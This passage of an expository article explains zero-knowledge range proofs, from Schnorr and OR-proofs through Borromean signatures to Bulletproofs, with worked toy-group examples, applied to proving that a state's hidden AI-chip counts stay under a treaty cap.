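| Prove equality | A claimed total and a proof that it is correct | Its exact value, if not already public |
| Prove the inequality | A range proof on D | That it is at most K |

All three need the range proofs on individual counts. A hidden −300,000 lowers an opened total just as effectively as a sealed one.

The equality proof, unlike an opening, keeps R secret. In the toy example, everyone subtracts the claimed total, 6G, from the combined commitment by multiplying 4 by the inverse of 18. This gives 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves 13, or 5H. The declarant then uses Schnorr's protocol, with H in place of G, to prove that it knows the 5. If it had claimed a wrong total, some copies of G would remain, and it could not know the discrete logarithm of the result to base H. This method suits cases where the total is already public, perhaps from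 export records, and the rival wants to know that the sealed counts account for all of it. It can also prove that two hidden totals are equal. In the basic version of *Provisions*, an exchange proves that its assets equal its debts without revealing either.

Publishing the total gives away more information with each report. Dagher and colleagues point out that an exchange's exact total may be commercially sensitive and that regular reports would reveal every change in it. A state that published its chip total each month would likewise show its rivals how fast it was adding chips, even if it never came near the cap.

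Even with the inequality proof, the rival still sees how many commitments there are. Dagher and colleagues suggest that an exchange could disguise its number of customers by adding fake customers with zero balances, which cannot lower the total. A chip declarant could add empty facilities in the same way, unless the agreement ties each commitment to a named site that inspectors can visit. Deng and Clark's scheme can also hide the number of customers, because it doesn't publish a separate commitment for each one. But it needs a trusted setup, a preliminary computation that is secure only if at least one participant is honest. Rival states could run one together, but hiding the number of facilities hardly seems worth the trouble.

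The bit lengths are public as well. The five original counts need 17, 17, 18, 16 and 19 bits. If the declarant published those lengths to save space, the rival could infer the size of each facility to within a factor of two by assuming that they were the shortest possible.

A short range for the headroom leaks information even without that assumption. An 18-bit range is enough for a headroom of 185,000, but it ends at 262,143, so the proof would also show that the total was at least 737,857. Maxwell's payment design deliberately allows something similar, letting a sender reveal a minimum amount to get a smaller proof. For chip declarations, the agreement should fix one length for all counts and a headroom range that reaches at least K, so that the lengths reveal nothing about a particular declarant.

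Finally, the rival learns from a valid proof that the total is within the cap. The proof can't show the opposite, because a declarant over the cap has no valid proof to publish. If a deadline passes without one, the rival has grounds for suspicion but can't tell whether the declarant is over the cap, or by how much.

A single declaration reveals nothing else. Dagher and colleagues state the equivalent result for exchanges, which is that someone who knew only the number of customers could convincingly imitate the whole published list of sealed balances and proofs.

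A series of declarations can reveal more than a single one if the declarant is careless. Dagher and colleagues warn that an exchange that updates only the changed balances shows how many customers were active. Similarly, a chip declarant that republished an old commitment would show that the site's count had stayed the same, so it should make a new commitment to every count each time. A burst of proofs also reveals trading activity, Gopalakrishna notes, even though each proof hides the amount. If a declarant had to file a new proof whenever it installed chips, the filing dates would show when it was expanding. Filing on fixed dates avoids this.

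## Proving a range one bit at a time

The simplest way to prove that the headroom is not negative is to write it in binary. The declarant commits to each bit separately, proves that each commitment holds 0 or 1, and lets anyone check that the bits encode the number inside D. Mysten Labs describes the method as folklore. The proofs are long, but an inspector can check a small one with pencil and paper.

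### Proving that a commitment holds 0

The proof for each bit uses Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of a discrete logarithm. Schnorr designed it for smart cards with slow processors (*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, 1991). Nearly all the card's work is computing the opening message T, which it can do before the challenge arrives.

A commitment to 0 is just rH, so the declarant can prove that a commitment holds 0 the same way it would prove a known total, with H in place of G and the blinding factor as the secret. In the toy group, the commitment 9 is 2H, so the secret is 2. The declarant picks w = 7 and sends T = 7H, or 2. If the challenge is e = 3, the answer is z = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, or 2 modulo 11. The verifier checks that zH equals T plus three copies of the commitment. The left side is 3^2 = 9, and the right side is 2 × 9^3, which is also 9.

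To pass this test with a commitment to some other number, a declarant would need to know two openings, one with that number and one with 0, and together they would give it the logarithm of H. To prove that a commitment holds 1, the declarant subtracts G and proves that the result holds 0. The same method works for any public number.

A cheating prover can still pass by guessing the challenge, but Schnorr showed that anyone who could pass more than twice as often as by guessing could also compute the secret logarithm in a reasonable time.

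*Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for proofs of this type, requires the prover to pick a new w for every proof. If the declarant reused w for the same commitment, a rival would have answers to two challenges for one T and could work out the blinding factor.

The argument that Schnorr's protocol reveals nothing assumes that the verifier picks the challenge e at random, but a dishonest verifier could make e depend on T. Schoenmakers (2026), in *Lecture Notes Cryptographic Protocols*, explains that a forger would then have to guess e, which takes about q attempts. With one-bit challenges, two attempts are enough on average, but the prover has to repeat the protocol many times to make cheating unlikely. Nobody knows of an attack that exploits this gap. It doesn't affect a published chip declaration, because a hash supplies the challenge and the rival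 can't choose it.

### Proving 0 or 1 without showing which

If B is a commitment to a bit, the declarant knows a number r such that either B = rH or B − G = rH. Proving openly which equation holds would reveal the bit. Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers (1994) solved this problem in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols* with an *OR-proof*, in which the prover fakes one of two Schnorr proofs.

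Anyone can fake a Schnorr proof by choosing its challenge in advance. In an OR-proof, the verifier sends a single challenge e, and the prover splits it into e₀ and e₁, which add up to e. The prover can fix one part beforehand and use it to fake one proof. The other part then depends on e, so the prover has to answer it honestly.

For example, the commitment 18 holds 1 with blinding factor 2. Subtracting G gives 18 × 12 = 216, which reduces to 9, or 2H. The declarant can prove that this result is a multiple of H, but has to fake the proof that 18 itself is one.

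1. For the fake, it picks e₀ = 4 and z₀ = 6 and works backwards to T₀ = z₀H − e₀B. Since 3^6 is 16 and 18^4 is 4, T₀ is 16 divided by 4, or 4.
2. For the real proof, it picks w = 8 and computes T₁ = 8H, or 6.
3. It sends T₀ = 4 and T₁ = 6. The verifier replies with e = 9.
4. The remaining part of the challenge is e₁ = 9 − 4 = 5, so the declarant answers z₁ = 8 + 5 × 2 = 18, or 7.
5. It sends both parts of the challenge, 4 and 5, and both answers, 6 and 7.

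The verifier makes three checks:

| Check | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| e₀ + e₁ = e | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| z₀H = T₀ + e₀B | 3^6 = 16 | 4 × 18^4 = 16 |
| z₁H = T₁ + e₁(B − G) | 3^7 = 2 | 6 × 9^5 = 48, or 2 |

Nothing in the record shows which half is fake. The element 18 is also 9H, so a different declarant could have used it to commit to 0 with blinding factor 9. If that declarant had picked w = 3 for the real proof and 5 and 7 for the fake, it would have sent the same numbers. For a given challenge, each declarant would produce this record with probability 1 in 11³, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the bit. Cramer and colleagues proved that this remains true when the verifier chooses its challenge dishonestly, so the gap in Schnorr's protocol doesn't expose the bit even in a live exchange.

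For soundness, suppose a prover could answer two different values of e after sending the same T₀ and T₁. Since e₀ and e₁ add up to e, at least one of them must differ between the two answers. The two answers in that half then give the blinding factor, as in Schnorr's protocol, so the prover must know an opening of B with 0 or with 1. If B held 2, the prover would have openings with two different numbers and could compute the logarithm of H.

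Gopalakrishna tried 2,000 random forgeries on a commitment to 2, and the verifier rejected them all. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that this tests the software and provides little evidence about the mathematics. A correct verifier would accept a random forgery with a probability of around 1 in 2^256.

### Publishing the bit proof

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the declarant hashes T₀, T₁ and B to get e. It then publishes only e₀, e₁, z₀ and z₁. The verifier recomputes T₀ and T₁ from these numbers and checks that the hash of T₀, T₁ and B equals e₀ + e₁.

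As in any such proof, the hash must cover the statement, which here means B. Otherwise a cheat can forge a proof, as Schoenmakers asks readers to show in an exercise. In one solution, the cheat chooses T₀ = 4H, or 12, and T₁ = 3G + 2H, or 3, before making a commitment. Suppose the hash of these two elements is 5. The cheat then commits to 7 with blinding factor 1, which gives B = 13 × 3 = 39, or 16. It publishes e₀ = 0, e₁ = 5, z₀ = 4 and z₁ = 7, and every check passes. The cheat found the 7 by solving for the value that makes the copies of G cancel.

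Orrù and Yun's draft leaves OR-proofs out of its scope and gives another way to prove that a commitment holds a bit. The prover shows that it knows three numbers b, r and s that satisfy two equations:

B = bG + rH

B = bB + sH

If b is 1, the second equation holds with s = 0. If b is anything else, rearranging that equation gives B = [s/(1 − b)]H, so B also opens to 0. A prover that cannot open B to two different numbers must then have b = 0. Like the OR-proof, the published proof consists of four numbers: one challenge and three answers.

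In both versions, the software handles 0 and 1 differently unless its programmers prevent it. For an OR-proof, Orrù and Yun recommend running the real and fake halves through the same code, so that the prover's running time doesn't reveal the bit.

### From bits to headroom

Cramer and colleagues' method also works with more than two alternatives. A declarant could use one OR-proof with a branch for every headroom from 0 to 1,048,575, but at 64 bytes per branch the proof would be about 67 megabytes. Proving each of 20 bits separately covers the same range with only 40 branches.

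Write the headroom as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on, where every b is 0 or 1. The declarant publishes a commitment Bᵢ to each bit with an OR-proof. Because commitments add and scale, anyone can compute

B₀ + 2B₁ + 4B₂ + ... + 2^(n − 1)Bₙ₋₁

and check that it equals D. If it does, D holds a number between 0 and 2^n − 1, because n bits cannot add up to anything else.

In the toy example, D is 18 and the declarant has a headroom of 2, which is 10 in binary. It commits to both bits with blinding factor 2:

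| Bit | Value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| b₀, worth 1 | 0 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| b₁, worth 2 | 1 | 2 × 9 = 18 |

The weighted sum is 9 × 18². Since 18² is 324, or 2 modulo 23, the result is 9 × 2 = 18, which equals D. B₁ is also 18, which is another coincidence of the small group. The OR-proof above is for B₁. In the proof for B₀, the declarant fakes the other half.

The blinding factors have to match too. D has blinding factor 6, and 2 + 2 × 2 is 6. In general, the declarant draws every bit's blinding factor at random except the one for b₀, which it calculates so that the weighted sum equals D's blinding factor. Gopalakrishna's system does something similar, so it needs no separate proof to connect the bits to the headroom.

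Using 2 for both bits keeps the arithmetic simple but would be a serious mistake in practice. A rival could divide 18 by 9, get 2, and recognise it as G. The rival would then know that the second bit is one more than the first, so the bits are 0 and 1 and the headroom is 2.

The OR-proofs are essential because the sum alone doesn't exclude negative numbers. For the declarant with six chips under a cap of 5, D is 8, which holds −1 with blinding factor 6. The declarant could put −1 in the first commitment and 0 in the second, again with blinding factor 2 for both. The first commitment would be 12 × 9 = 108, which is 16 modulo 23, and the second would be 9. Their weighted sum is 16 × 9² = 8 modulo 23, which matches D, so the check passes. In a full-sized group, however, the declarant could not produce an OR-proof for the commitment to −1.

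In the five-facility example, the headroom of 185,000 is 00101101001010101000 in binary. The declarant publishes 20 commitments, one for each bit. Eight of them hold 1, but the rival cannot tell how many do. Each facility's count also needs a bit-by-bit range proof. For these counts, the declarant can publish only the bit commitments, and everyone can compute Vᵢ as their weighted sum.

### Why the proof is long

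Each bit needs its own commitment and OR-proof, so the total size grows in proportion to the number of bits. On Bitcoin's curve, a commitment takes 33 bytes and the four numbers in a proof take 32 bytes each, which makes 161 bytes per bit. The five counts and the headroom have 120 bits in total, so their commitments and proofs take about 19 kilobytes. A declarant with a hundred facilities would need about 325 kilobytes.

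These sizes are small for a treaty, and speed matters little if states file only a few times a year. Gopalakrishna wrote a bit-by-bit prover and verifier in about 300 lines of Python to make them easy to audit, and considers them too slow for anything except offline checks. Chip declarations can be checked offline, and a rival state could reasonably prefer a program its own experts can read in an afternoon to a faster one they have to take on trust.

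A payment network has more reason to save space, because its members must download and check proofs for a constant stream of payments. Maxwell therefore compressed the bit-by-bit proof for hidden Bitcoin amounts, starting from a version by Schoenmakers. Maxwell describes each OR-proof as a *ring signature*, which proves that the signer holds one of several private keys without revealing which. Here the public keys are elements such as B and B − G, and the private key is the blinding factor.

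Maxwell's main reduction in proof size came from a new design called a Borromean ring signature. An ordinary OR-proof publishes a challenge and an answer for every branch. Here, each branch's challenge comes from a hash involving the previous branch, so the proof needs only the answers and one starting value shared by all the rings. This halves the size of the signature data. Blockstream's help page *Borromean ring signatures* describes the same design in use on the company's Liquid network, with one ring for each digit of the hidden amount.

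Maxwell also replaced bits with base-4 digits, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A ring for such a digit has four branches, three of them fake. For a 32-bit value, the choice of base has the following effect:

| Base | Digits | Branches in all | Branches plus commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 16 | 8 | 128 | 136 |

Base 4 halves the number of commitments without increasing the total number of branches. In larger bases, the extra branches outweigh the savings. The prover can also leave out one digit's commitment, since the verifier can compute it by dividing the others out of the total commitment. In the toy example, dividing D by 18² gives 18/2 = 9, which is B₀.

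These changes cut the proof for a 32-bit value from 5,152 bytes in the plain version to 2,564 bytes. The 64 answers, 15 commitments and one starting value, at about 32 bytes each, make up nearly all of the shorter proof. Maxwell's program could verify more than 1,300 such proofs per second on a desktop processor of the time.

Senders could shrink the proof further by revealing some information. Maxwell's format lets them publish a power of ten and prove only the digits in front of it. A headroom of 185,000 would become 185 × 10³, which needs 8 bits instead of 18, but the rival would learn that the headroom ends in three zeros. For a headroom of 185,432, the declarant could publish 432 as a minimum and prove the remaining 185,000 in the same way, but this would reveal the last three digits. In a chip agreement, saving a few hundred bytes doesn't justify revealing this information.

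A range proof can also carry a hidden message, which could be more useful for inspections. Much of the proof consists of numbers that look random, and Maxwell found a way to encode a message in them of up to 80% of the proof's size. Only someone who shares a secret with the prover can read it. In payments, the sender uses this to give the recipient the amount and the blinding factor. A declarant could likewise put the opening of a facility's commitment inside its range proof and give an inspector the secret when a visit is due.

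Even with Maxwell's size reductions, the proof's size is proportional to the number of bits, because each digit has its own ring and all but one have their own commitment.

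## How a Bulletproof works

A Bulletproof commits to all the bits in a single group element and checks them together with one equation, instead of giving every bit its own commitment and OR-proof. Bünz and colleagues posted the protocol in November 2017. They took its central technique from a 2016 paper by Bootle and others and cut the communication it needs by a factor of three. Shashank Agrawal came up with the name, a pun on the proof's short length and solid assumptions.

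Let V be a commitment to the number v with blinding factor γ. In the toy example, V is the headroom commitment D = 18, with v = 2 and γ = 6.

### Three conditions on a list of bits

A *vector* is a list of numbers. The declarant writes v as a vector of n bits, a_L, with the lowest bit first. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives a second vector, a_R. For v = 2 and n = 2, a_L is (0, 1) and a_R is (−1, 0).

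To form the *inner product* ⟨a, b⟩ of two vectors, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the matching entries without adding them. Write **1** for the vector (1, 1, 1, ...), **2** for (1, 2, 4, ...) and **0** for a vector of zeros. Three conditions then make v a valid n-bit number:

| Condition | For v = 2 |
|---|---|
| ⟨a_L, **2**⟩ = v | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
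| a_R = a_L − **1** | (−1, 0) = (0, 1) − (1, 1) |
| a_L ∘ a_R = **0** | (0 × −1, 1 × 0) = (0, 0) |

The third condition replaces the OR-proofs, because a number times one less than itself is 0 only if the number is 0 or 1. The vector (2, 0) meets the first condition, since 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. But its a_R is (1, −1), so the products are (2, 0) and it fails the third.

### Folding the conditions into one equation

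For n bits, these conditions amount to 2n + 1 separate equations. The verifier compresses them with random numbers.

Suppose the declarant claims that a hidden vector contains only zeros. The verifier can't just check that the entries sum to 0, because nonzero entries can cancel. In the toy group, the non-bit entries 2 and 5 give the products 2 × 1 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 20, which sum to 22, or 0 modulo 11. The verifier therefore waits until the declarant has committed to the vectors, then picks a random number y and weights the entries by **y** = (1, y, y², ...). The sum becomes 2 + 20y, which is 0 modulo 11 only if y is 1. With n entries, a false claim passes for at most n − 1 values of y, a negligible fraction when q is near 2^252.

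The second and third conditions now say that ⟨a_L − **1** − a_R, **y**⟩ and ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ **y**⟩ are both 0. A second random number, z, combines them with the first condition in the same way:

z²⟨a_L, **2**⟩ + z⟨a_L − **1** − a_R, **y**⟩ + ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ **y**⟩ = z²v

The rest of the protocol needs a single inner product, with a_L on one side of the comma and a_R on the other. RareSkills' *Range Proof*, a tutorial, works through the algebra, which leads to:

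⟨a_L − z**1**, **y** ∘ (a_R + z**1**) + z²**2**⟩ = z²v + δ(y, z)

δ(y, z) = (z − z²)⟨**1**, **y**⟩ − z³⟨**1**, **2**⟩

The term δ(y, z) collects everything left over from the rearrangement. It contains no secrets, so the verifier can calculate it.

With y = 3 and z = 2, the headroom of 2 gives the left vector (−2, −1) and the right vector (1, 6) + (4, 8) = (5, 14), so their inner product is −10 − 14 = −24. On the other side of the equation, z²v = 8 and δ = −2 × 4 − 8 × 3 = −32, which add up to −24. Both sides are therefore 9 modulo 11. The false vector (2, 0) would give an inner product of −22, which is 0 modulo 11, so the equation would fail.

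### Masking the vectors

The declarant can't simply send the two vectors. The verifier knows z, so it could add 2 to each entry of (−2, −1) and read off the bits. The declarant therefore picks two random vectors, s_L and s_R, and uses them as masks:

l(X) = a_L − z**1** + s_L X

r(X) = **y** ∘ (a_R + z**1** + s_R X) + z²**2**

t(X) = ⟨l(X), r(X)⟩ = t₀ + t₁X + t₂X²

At X = 0 the masks vanish and the two original vectors remain, so the constant term t₀ is z²v + δ(y, z), the value the declarant has to prove. The declarant reveals l and r at one other point, which the verifier chooses.

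The exchange has five steps:

1. The declarant sends a commitment A to the vectors a_L and a_R, and a commitment M to the masks.
2. The verifier replies with y and z.
3. The declarant works out t(X) and sends T₁ = t₁G + τ₁H and T₂ = t₂G + τ₂H, which are Pedersen commitments to t₁ and t₂.
4. The verifier replies with a random u other than 0.
5. The declarant sends l = l(u), r = r(u), their inner product t̂, and two numbers, τ and μ, that combine the blinding factors.

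A and M are *vector commitments*, which extend Pedersen's scheme by giving each entry its own public element. The entries of a_L use G₁ to Gₙ, and those of a_R use H₁ to Hₙ. A is the sum of each entry multiplied by its element, plus αH for blinding. M, which Bünz and colleagues call S, has the same form, with the blinding factor ρ. Each commitment is a single group element, however many bits there are.

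The declarant doesn't send a commitment to t₀, because the verifier can derive one from V. It checks that

t̂G + τH = z²V + δ(y, z)G + uT₁ + u²T₂

where an honest declarant has computed τ as z²γ + uτ₁ + u²τ₂. The right side is a commitment to z²v + δ(y, z) + t₁u + t₂u². If the bits in A didn't encode v, the constant term would be wrong, and two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of u. A false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most 2/q.

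For the toy headroom, let s_L be (1, 4) and s_R be (2, 1). Modulo 11, this gives:

l(X) = (9 + X, 10 + 4X)

r(X) = (5 + 2X, 3 + 3X)

t(X) = 9 + 10X + 3X²

With τ₁ = 3 and τ₂ = 4, T₁ is 12 × 4 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23, and T₂ is 8 × 12 = 96, which is 4. If the verifier picks u = 6, the declarant answers with l = (4, 1), r = (6, 10), t̂ = 1 and τ = 10. The left side of the check is 2 × 3^10, which is 16 modulo 23. The right side is 18^4 × 2^1 × 2^6 × 4^3, where the last exponent is u² = 36 reduced modulo 11. The four factors reduce to 4, 2, 18 and 18, and their product is also 16.

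The verifier also has to check that l and r came from the vectors in A and M. The entries of r carry the weights 1, y, y² and so on, but the declarant made A before it knew y. The verifier makes up for this by dividing the second set of public elements by the same weights, so that H′ᵢ is Hᵢ divided by y^(i−1). It then computes

P = A + uM − μH + (public terms in y and z)

and compares it with the sum of every entry of l times its Gᵢ and every entry of r times its H′ᵢ. Here μ is α + uρ, which removes the blinding. For the toy proof, let G₁ be 4, G₂ be 8, H₁ be 16 and H₂ be 13. H′₁ is still 16, and H′₂ is 18, since three copies of 18 make 13. With α = 9 and ρ = 10, A is 9, M is 12 and μ is 3, and both sides come to 13.

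The masks keep the bits secret because each possible a_L has exactly one s_L that gives the same l. For example, a declarant with a headroom of 3 would have a_L = (1, 1), and with s_L = (10, 4) it would also have sent l = (4, 1). The blinding factors hide the contents of A, M, T₁ and T₂ in the same way, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal v. But the declarant must use new masks for every proof. If it revealed l at two different values of u with the same masks and the same z, a rival could draw a line through the two points, follow it back to X = 0 and recover the bits.

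### Halving the vectors

At this stage the proof still contains 2n numbers for l and r. A 32-bit proof would take 71 numbers and group elements, or about 2.3 kilobytes, which is less than half the size of the plain bit-by-bit proof. The *inner-product argument* shrinks it further. It lets the declarant prove that it knows two vectors that match P and have the inner product t̂, without sending them. The argument doesn't have to hide l and r, because the masks have already made them safe to reveal.

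Each round cuts both vectors in half and blends the halves. For vectors a and b, the declarant first works out two *cross terms*:

c_L = ⟨first half of a, second half of b⟩

c_R = ⟨second half of a, first half of b⟩

The verifier then sends a random challenge e, and the declarant computes the shorter vectors:

a′ = e × (first half of a) + e⁻¹ × (second half of a)

b′ = e⁻¹ × (first half of b) + e × (second half of b)

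Multiplying these out shows why the blend uses both e and its inverse. They cancel in the products that belong to the original inner product and leave powers of e only on the cross terms:

⟨a′, b′⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ + e²c_L + e⁻²c_R

The toy proof works modulo 11, with a = l = (4, 1) and b = r = (6, 10). Their inner product is 34 ≡ 1, and the cross terms are 4 × 10 = 40 ≡ 7 and 1 × 6 = 6. If e is 3, its inverse is 4, so a′ is 12 + 4 = 16 ≡ 5 and b′ is 24 + 30 = 54 ≡ 10. Their product is 50 ≡ 6. The formula gives the same result, 1 + 9 × 7 + 5 × 6 = 94 ≡ 6.

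zkSecurity's *Unfolding the Bulletproofs Magic* points out that these equations alone wouldn't stop a cheat from starting with invented vectors that have the right inner product. The real protocol therefore runs on commitments. It encodes the inner product as a multiple of another public element, Q, and the verifier starts from P + t̂Q. In each round, the declarant sends two group elements, L and R (this R is unrelated to the sum of the blinding factors). L contains c_L times Q, R contains c_R times Q, and both include matching cross terms for the public elements. The verifier also folds the public elements, with e and e⁻¹ swapped, and adds e²L + e⁻²R to its running total.

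The declarant must send L and R before it learns e. Otherwise, it could solve for a pair that made a false inner product pass. For the same reason, the verifier multiplies Q by a fresh random number only after the declarant has sent t̂.

Once each vector has shrunk to one number, the declarant sends both numbers. In the toy proof, Q = 6, so P + t̂Q is 13 × 6 = 78, which reduces to 9. L is 9 and R is 16, so the running total becomes 9 × 9^9 × 16^5, which reduces to 16. The folded public elements are 18 and 8. The declarant's two numbers are 5 and 10, and their product reduces to 6. The verifier uses these three values as exponents and computes 18^5 × 8^10 × 6^6. This reduces to 3 × 3 × 12 = 108, and then to 16, which matches the running total, so the proof is valid.

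The complete toy proof contains the following values:

| Part | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Commits to the bits | 9 |
| M | Commits to the masks | 12 |
| T₁, T₂ | Commit to two coefficients of t(X) | 2, 4 |
| t̂ | Value of t(X) at u | 1 |
| τ, μ | Combined blinding factors | 10, 3 |
| L, R | One pair for each halving | 9, 16 |
| a, b | The last two numbers | 5, 10 |

For n = 2, the proof contains six group elements and five ordinary numbers, or eleven values in total. Reducing n entries to one takes log₂(n) halvings, and each adds two group elements, so a proof for n entries contains 2 log₂(n) + 9 values. If n is not a power of two, the declarant pads the vectors to the next power of two.

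With full-size values of 32 bytes each, the toy proof would take 352 bytes, slightly more than the 322 bytes of a two-bit proof by the bit-by-bit method. A 32-bit proof takes 608 bytes as a Bulletproof and 5,152 bytes by the bit-by-bit method. Doubling the number of bits doubles the size of the bit-by-bit proof but adds only 64 bytes to a Bulletproof.

The proof gets shorter, but the declarant and the verifier both still have to handle a pair of public elements for every bit. Bünz and colleagues save the verifier time by leaving the folding until the end and doing it in one large calculation, which is much faster than multiplying each element separately.

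### One proof for the whole declaration

A chip declaration needs a range proof for every count and another for the headroom. The declarant can make a separate Bulletproof for each, or join the bits of all the numbers into one long vector and prove all the ranges with a single Bulletproof.

The main change is in the first condition, where the combined equation multiplies the first number by z², the second by z³, the third by z⁴ and so on, instead of multiplying a single v by z². In the check on t̂, the verifier replaces z²V with the commitments weighted in the same way. If all the numbers had the same weight, the proof would show only that the bits encode the correct sum. A commitment to −300,000 at an invented site could then pass if the bits for another site encoded a number 300,000 too low. The different powers of z prevent this, because the declarant doesn't know z when it commits to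 the bits.

A proof for m numbers of n bits each has 2 log₂(mn) + 9 values, only 2 log₂(m) more than a proof for one number. For the five facilities under a cap of a million, the numbers are the five counts and one headroom. Treating each as a 32-bit number and adding two zeros, which don't affect the total, conveniently gives eight numbers with 256 bits altogether. Since 256 is 2^8, the proof has 2 × 8 + 9 = 25 values and takes 800 bytes.

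The 20-bit ranges used earlier would need 120 bits, or 128 after padding, and save only 64 bytes. The wider ranges are also safe from wraparound, which could happen only if the group order were below about 26 billion.

The five count commitments add 160 bytes. The headroom commitment adds none, because the rival computes it. The declaration therefore takes less than a kilobyte, compared with about 19 kilobytes for the bit-by-bit version. With a hundred facilities, the proof would grow to 1,056 bytes and the commitments to 3,200 bytes, compared with about 325 kilobytes for the bit-by-bit version.

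If a single proof for the whole declaration fails, the rival can't tell which number is invalid. This drawback hardly matters when the agreement requires every number to be valid.

This method assumes that one party knows every count, but Bünz and colleagues also describe how several parties can build a joint proof without showing each other their counts.

### Measured costs

Gopalakrishna measured both kinds of proof in August 2026 on one virtual core of an Intel Xeon server processor, with a reported clock speed of 2.10 GHz and 4 gigabytes of memory. The Bulletproofs program is in Rust, a fast compiled language, and the bit-by-bit program is the short Python one. These are median results for proving that one number is in range:

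| Bits | Bulletproof size | Time to prove | Time to verify | Bit-by-bit size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms | 56.5 KB | 1,450 ms | 1,500 ms |

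The Bulletproof sizes match the formula exactly. The comparison between the two methods is less reliable, because Gopalakrishna's Python program uses nearly 900 bytes per bit, more than five times what a compact encoding needs. Python is also much slower than Rust. Maxwell's older ring-signature program verified a 32-bit proof in less than a millisecond. So the clear advantage of Bulletproofs is their small size, and most of the speed difference in the table probably comes from the software.

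Gopalakrishna also measured the benefit of proving several 64-bit numbers together:

| Numbers | Size of joint proof | Size of separate proofs | Time to verify joint proof | Time to verify separate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 bytes | 1,344 bytes | 2.9 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 4 | 800 bytes | 2,688 bytes | 4.3 ms | 7.1 ms |
| 8 | 864 bytes | 5,376 bytes | 7.4 ms | 14.2 ms |
| 16 | 928 bytes | 10,752 bytes | 13.7 ms | 28.5 ms |

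Four 64-bit numbers have 256 bits, the same as the eight 32-bit statements in the chip example, so the rival would need about 4 milliseconds to verify that declaration. Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of statements and reached about 173 milliseconds for sixteen, so proving the chip declaration would probably take around 45 milliseconds.

For a hundred facilities, the proof would cover 4,096 bits after padding. Bünz and colleagues timed a proof covering that many bits on a laptop processor throttled to 2 GHz. The proof took about 1.6 seconds to make and 0.11 seconds to verify. Gopalakrishna presents the newer timings as evidence of feasibility rather than as production benchmarks, since they come from a single run on a shared machine. But even a hundredfold error wouldn't matter for such infrequent declarations.

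### What the proof assumes

A Bulletproof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the declarant doesn't know any discrete logarithm relation among the public elements. In the chip proof, these elements are G, H, Q and 512 others used for the vectors.

If the declarant knew how two of the generators were related, it could change the bits after committing to them. In the toy group, G₂ = 8 is seven copies of G₁ = 4, so the commitment A fits both the bits (0, 1) and the vector (7, 0). The declarant could then give a proof that passes verification for a number outside the range. Lewis and colleagues exploited the same weakness in the Swiss voting system.

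The remedy is again to derive every element from a public text with a hash function. Bulletproofs therefore need no trusted setup, so rival states do not run the risk that someone keeps the secret numbers from such a setup and uses them to forge proofs.

The second assumption, which the Fiat–Shamir transform relies on, is that hash outputs are as good as random. Cryptographers call this idealisation the *random oracle model*, and no real hash function satisfies it perfectly.

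A proof with so many rounds also needs a more careful security argument than Schnorr's protocol. Answers to two challenges are enough to extract the secret from a Schnorr prover, but each halving in a Bulletproof requires answers to four. With the published version, a cheat might also try to alter an honest party's proof into a proof of something else. Ganesh, Orlandi and colleagues (2023) show that this is infeasible for Bulletproofs in the random oracle model.

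If the first assumption failed, a declarant could exceed the cap and still produce a valid proof, but old declarations would remain secret.

### What the hash must cover

Each challenge has to come from a hash of everything that precedes it, starting with the statement itself. The declarant hashes the statement with A and M to get y, and includes y in the hash that gives z. It adds T₁ and T₂ before deriving u, and each L and R before deriving the next e. For a chip declaration, the statement should include the following items:

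| Item | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every count commitment and the headroom commitment | The declarant could choose a commitment to fit a finished proof |
| The cap, the bit lengths and any weights for chip types | The parties could dispute which version of the agreement the proof was for |
| The declaration date | The declarant could file an old declaration again after buying more chips |
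| The identities of the parties | Another state could copy the commitments and proof and file them as its own |
| The list of sites, in order | The declarant could later claim that a commitment belonged to a different site |

The proof shows only that someone knew the openings, so a state far over its cap could submit an ally's valid declaration as its own, and every equation would hold. Including the declarant's name in the hash that produces the challenges prevents this. A rival checking the copy would compute the hash with the copying state's name, get different challenges, and reject the proof.

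The declarant writes the date, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Gopalakrishna's system solves the equivalent problem by having the verifier issue a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, for every request, which the proof must include in its hash. A rival could publish a nonce shortly before each filing deadline, which would show that the declarant made the proof after the nonce appeared.

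Gopalakrishna's hash also covers the rule version, the order and the identities of both trading programs. In tests, the verifier rejected valid proofs that were replayed with a different nonce, rule version or order. For the same reason, any change to the cap invalidates proofs made under the old one, so an agreement would need to specify which cap applies to declarations filed around the time of a change.

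Even specialists have made mistakes here. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* (2022) showed that the original paper's instructions left V out of the hash, which let a cheat finish a proof and then solve for a V that held an out-of-range number. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 flaws of this kind across 12 proof systems, including Bulletproofs.

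A chip declarant could use the attack on a single Bulletproof even though it yields a random number. The declarant could commit truthfully to every real site, then solve for the commitment of an invented site, which would serve the same purpose as the hidden −300,000.

Trail of Bits found the flaw in three software libraries. Bünz and colleagues corrected their paper in April 2022 and now recommend using an established library for the hashing, such as Merlin. Merlin came out of the Rust implementation of Bulletproofs, and Gopalakrishna's system uses it. A library can ensure that each challenge depends on every earlier message, but the parties still have to give it the full statement.

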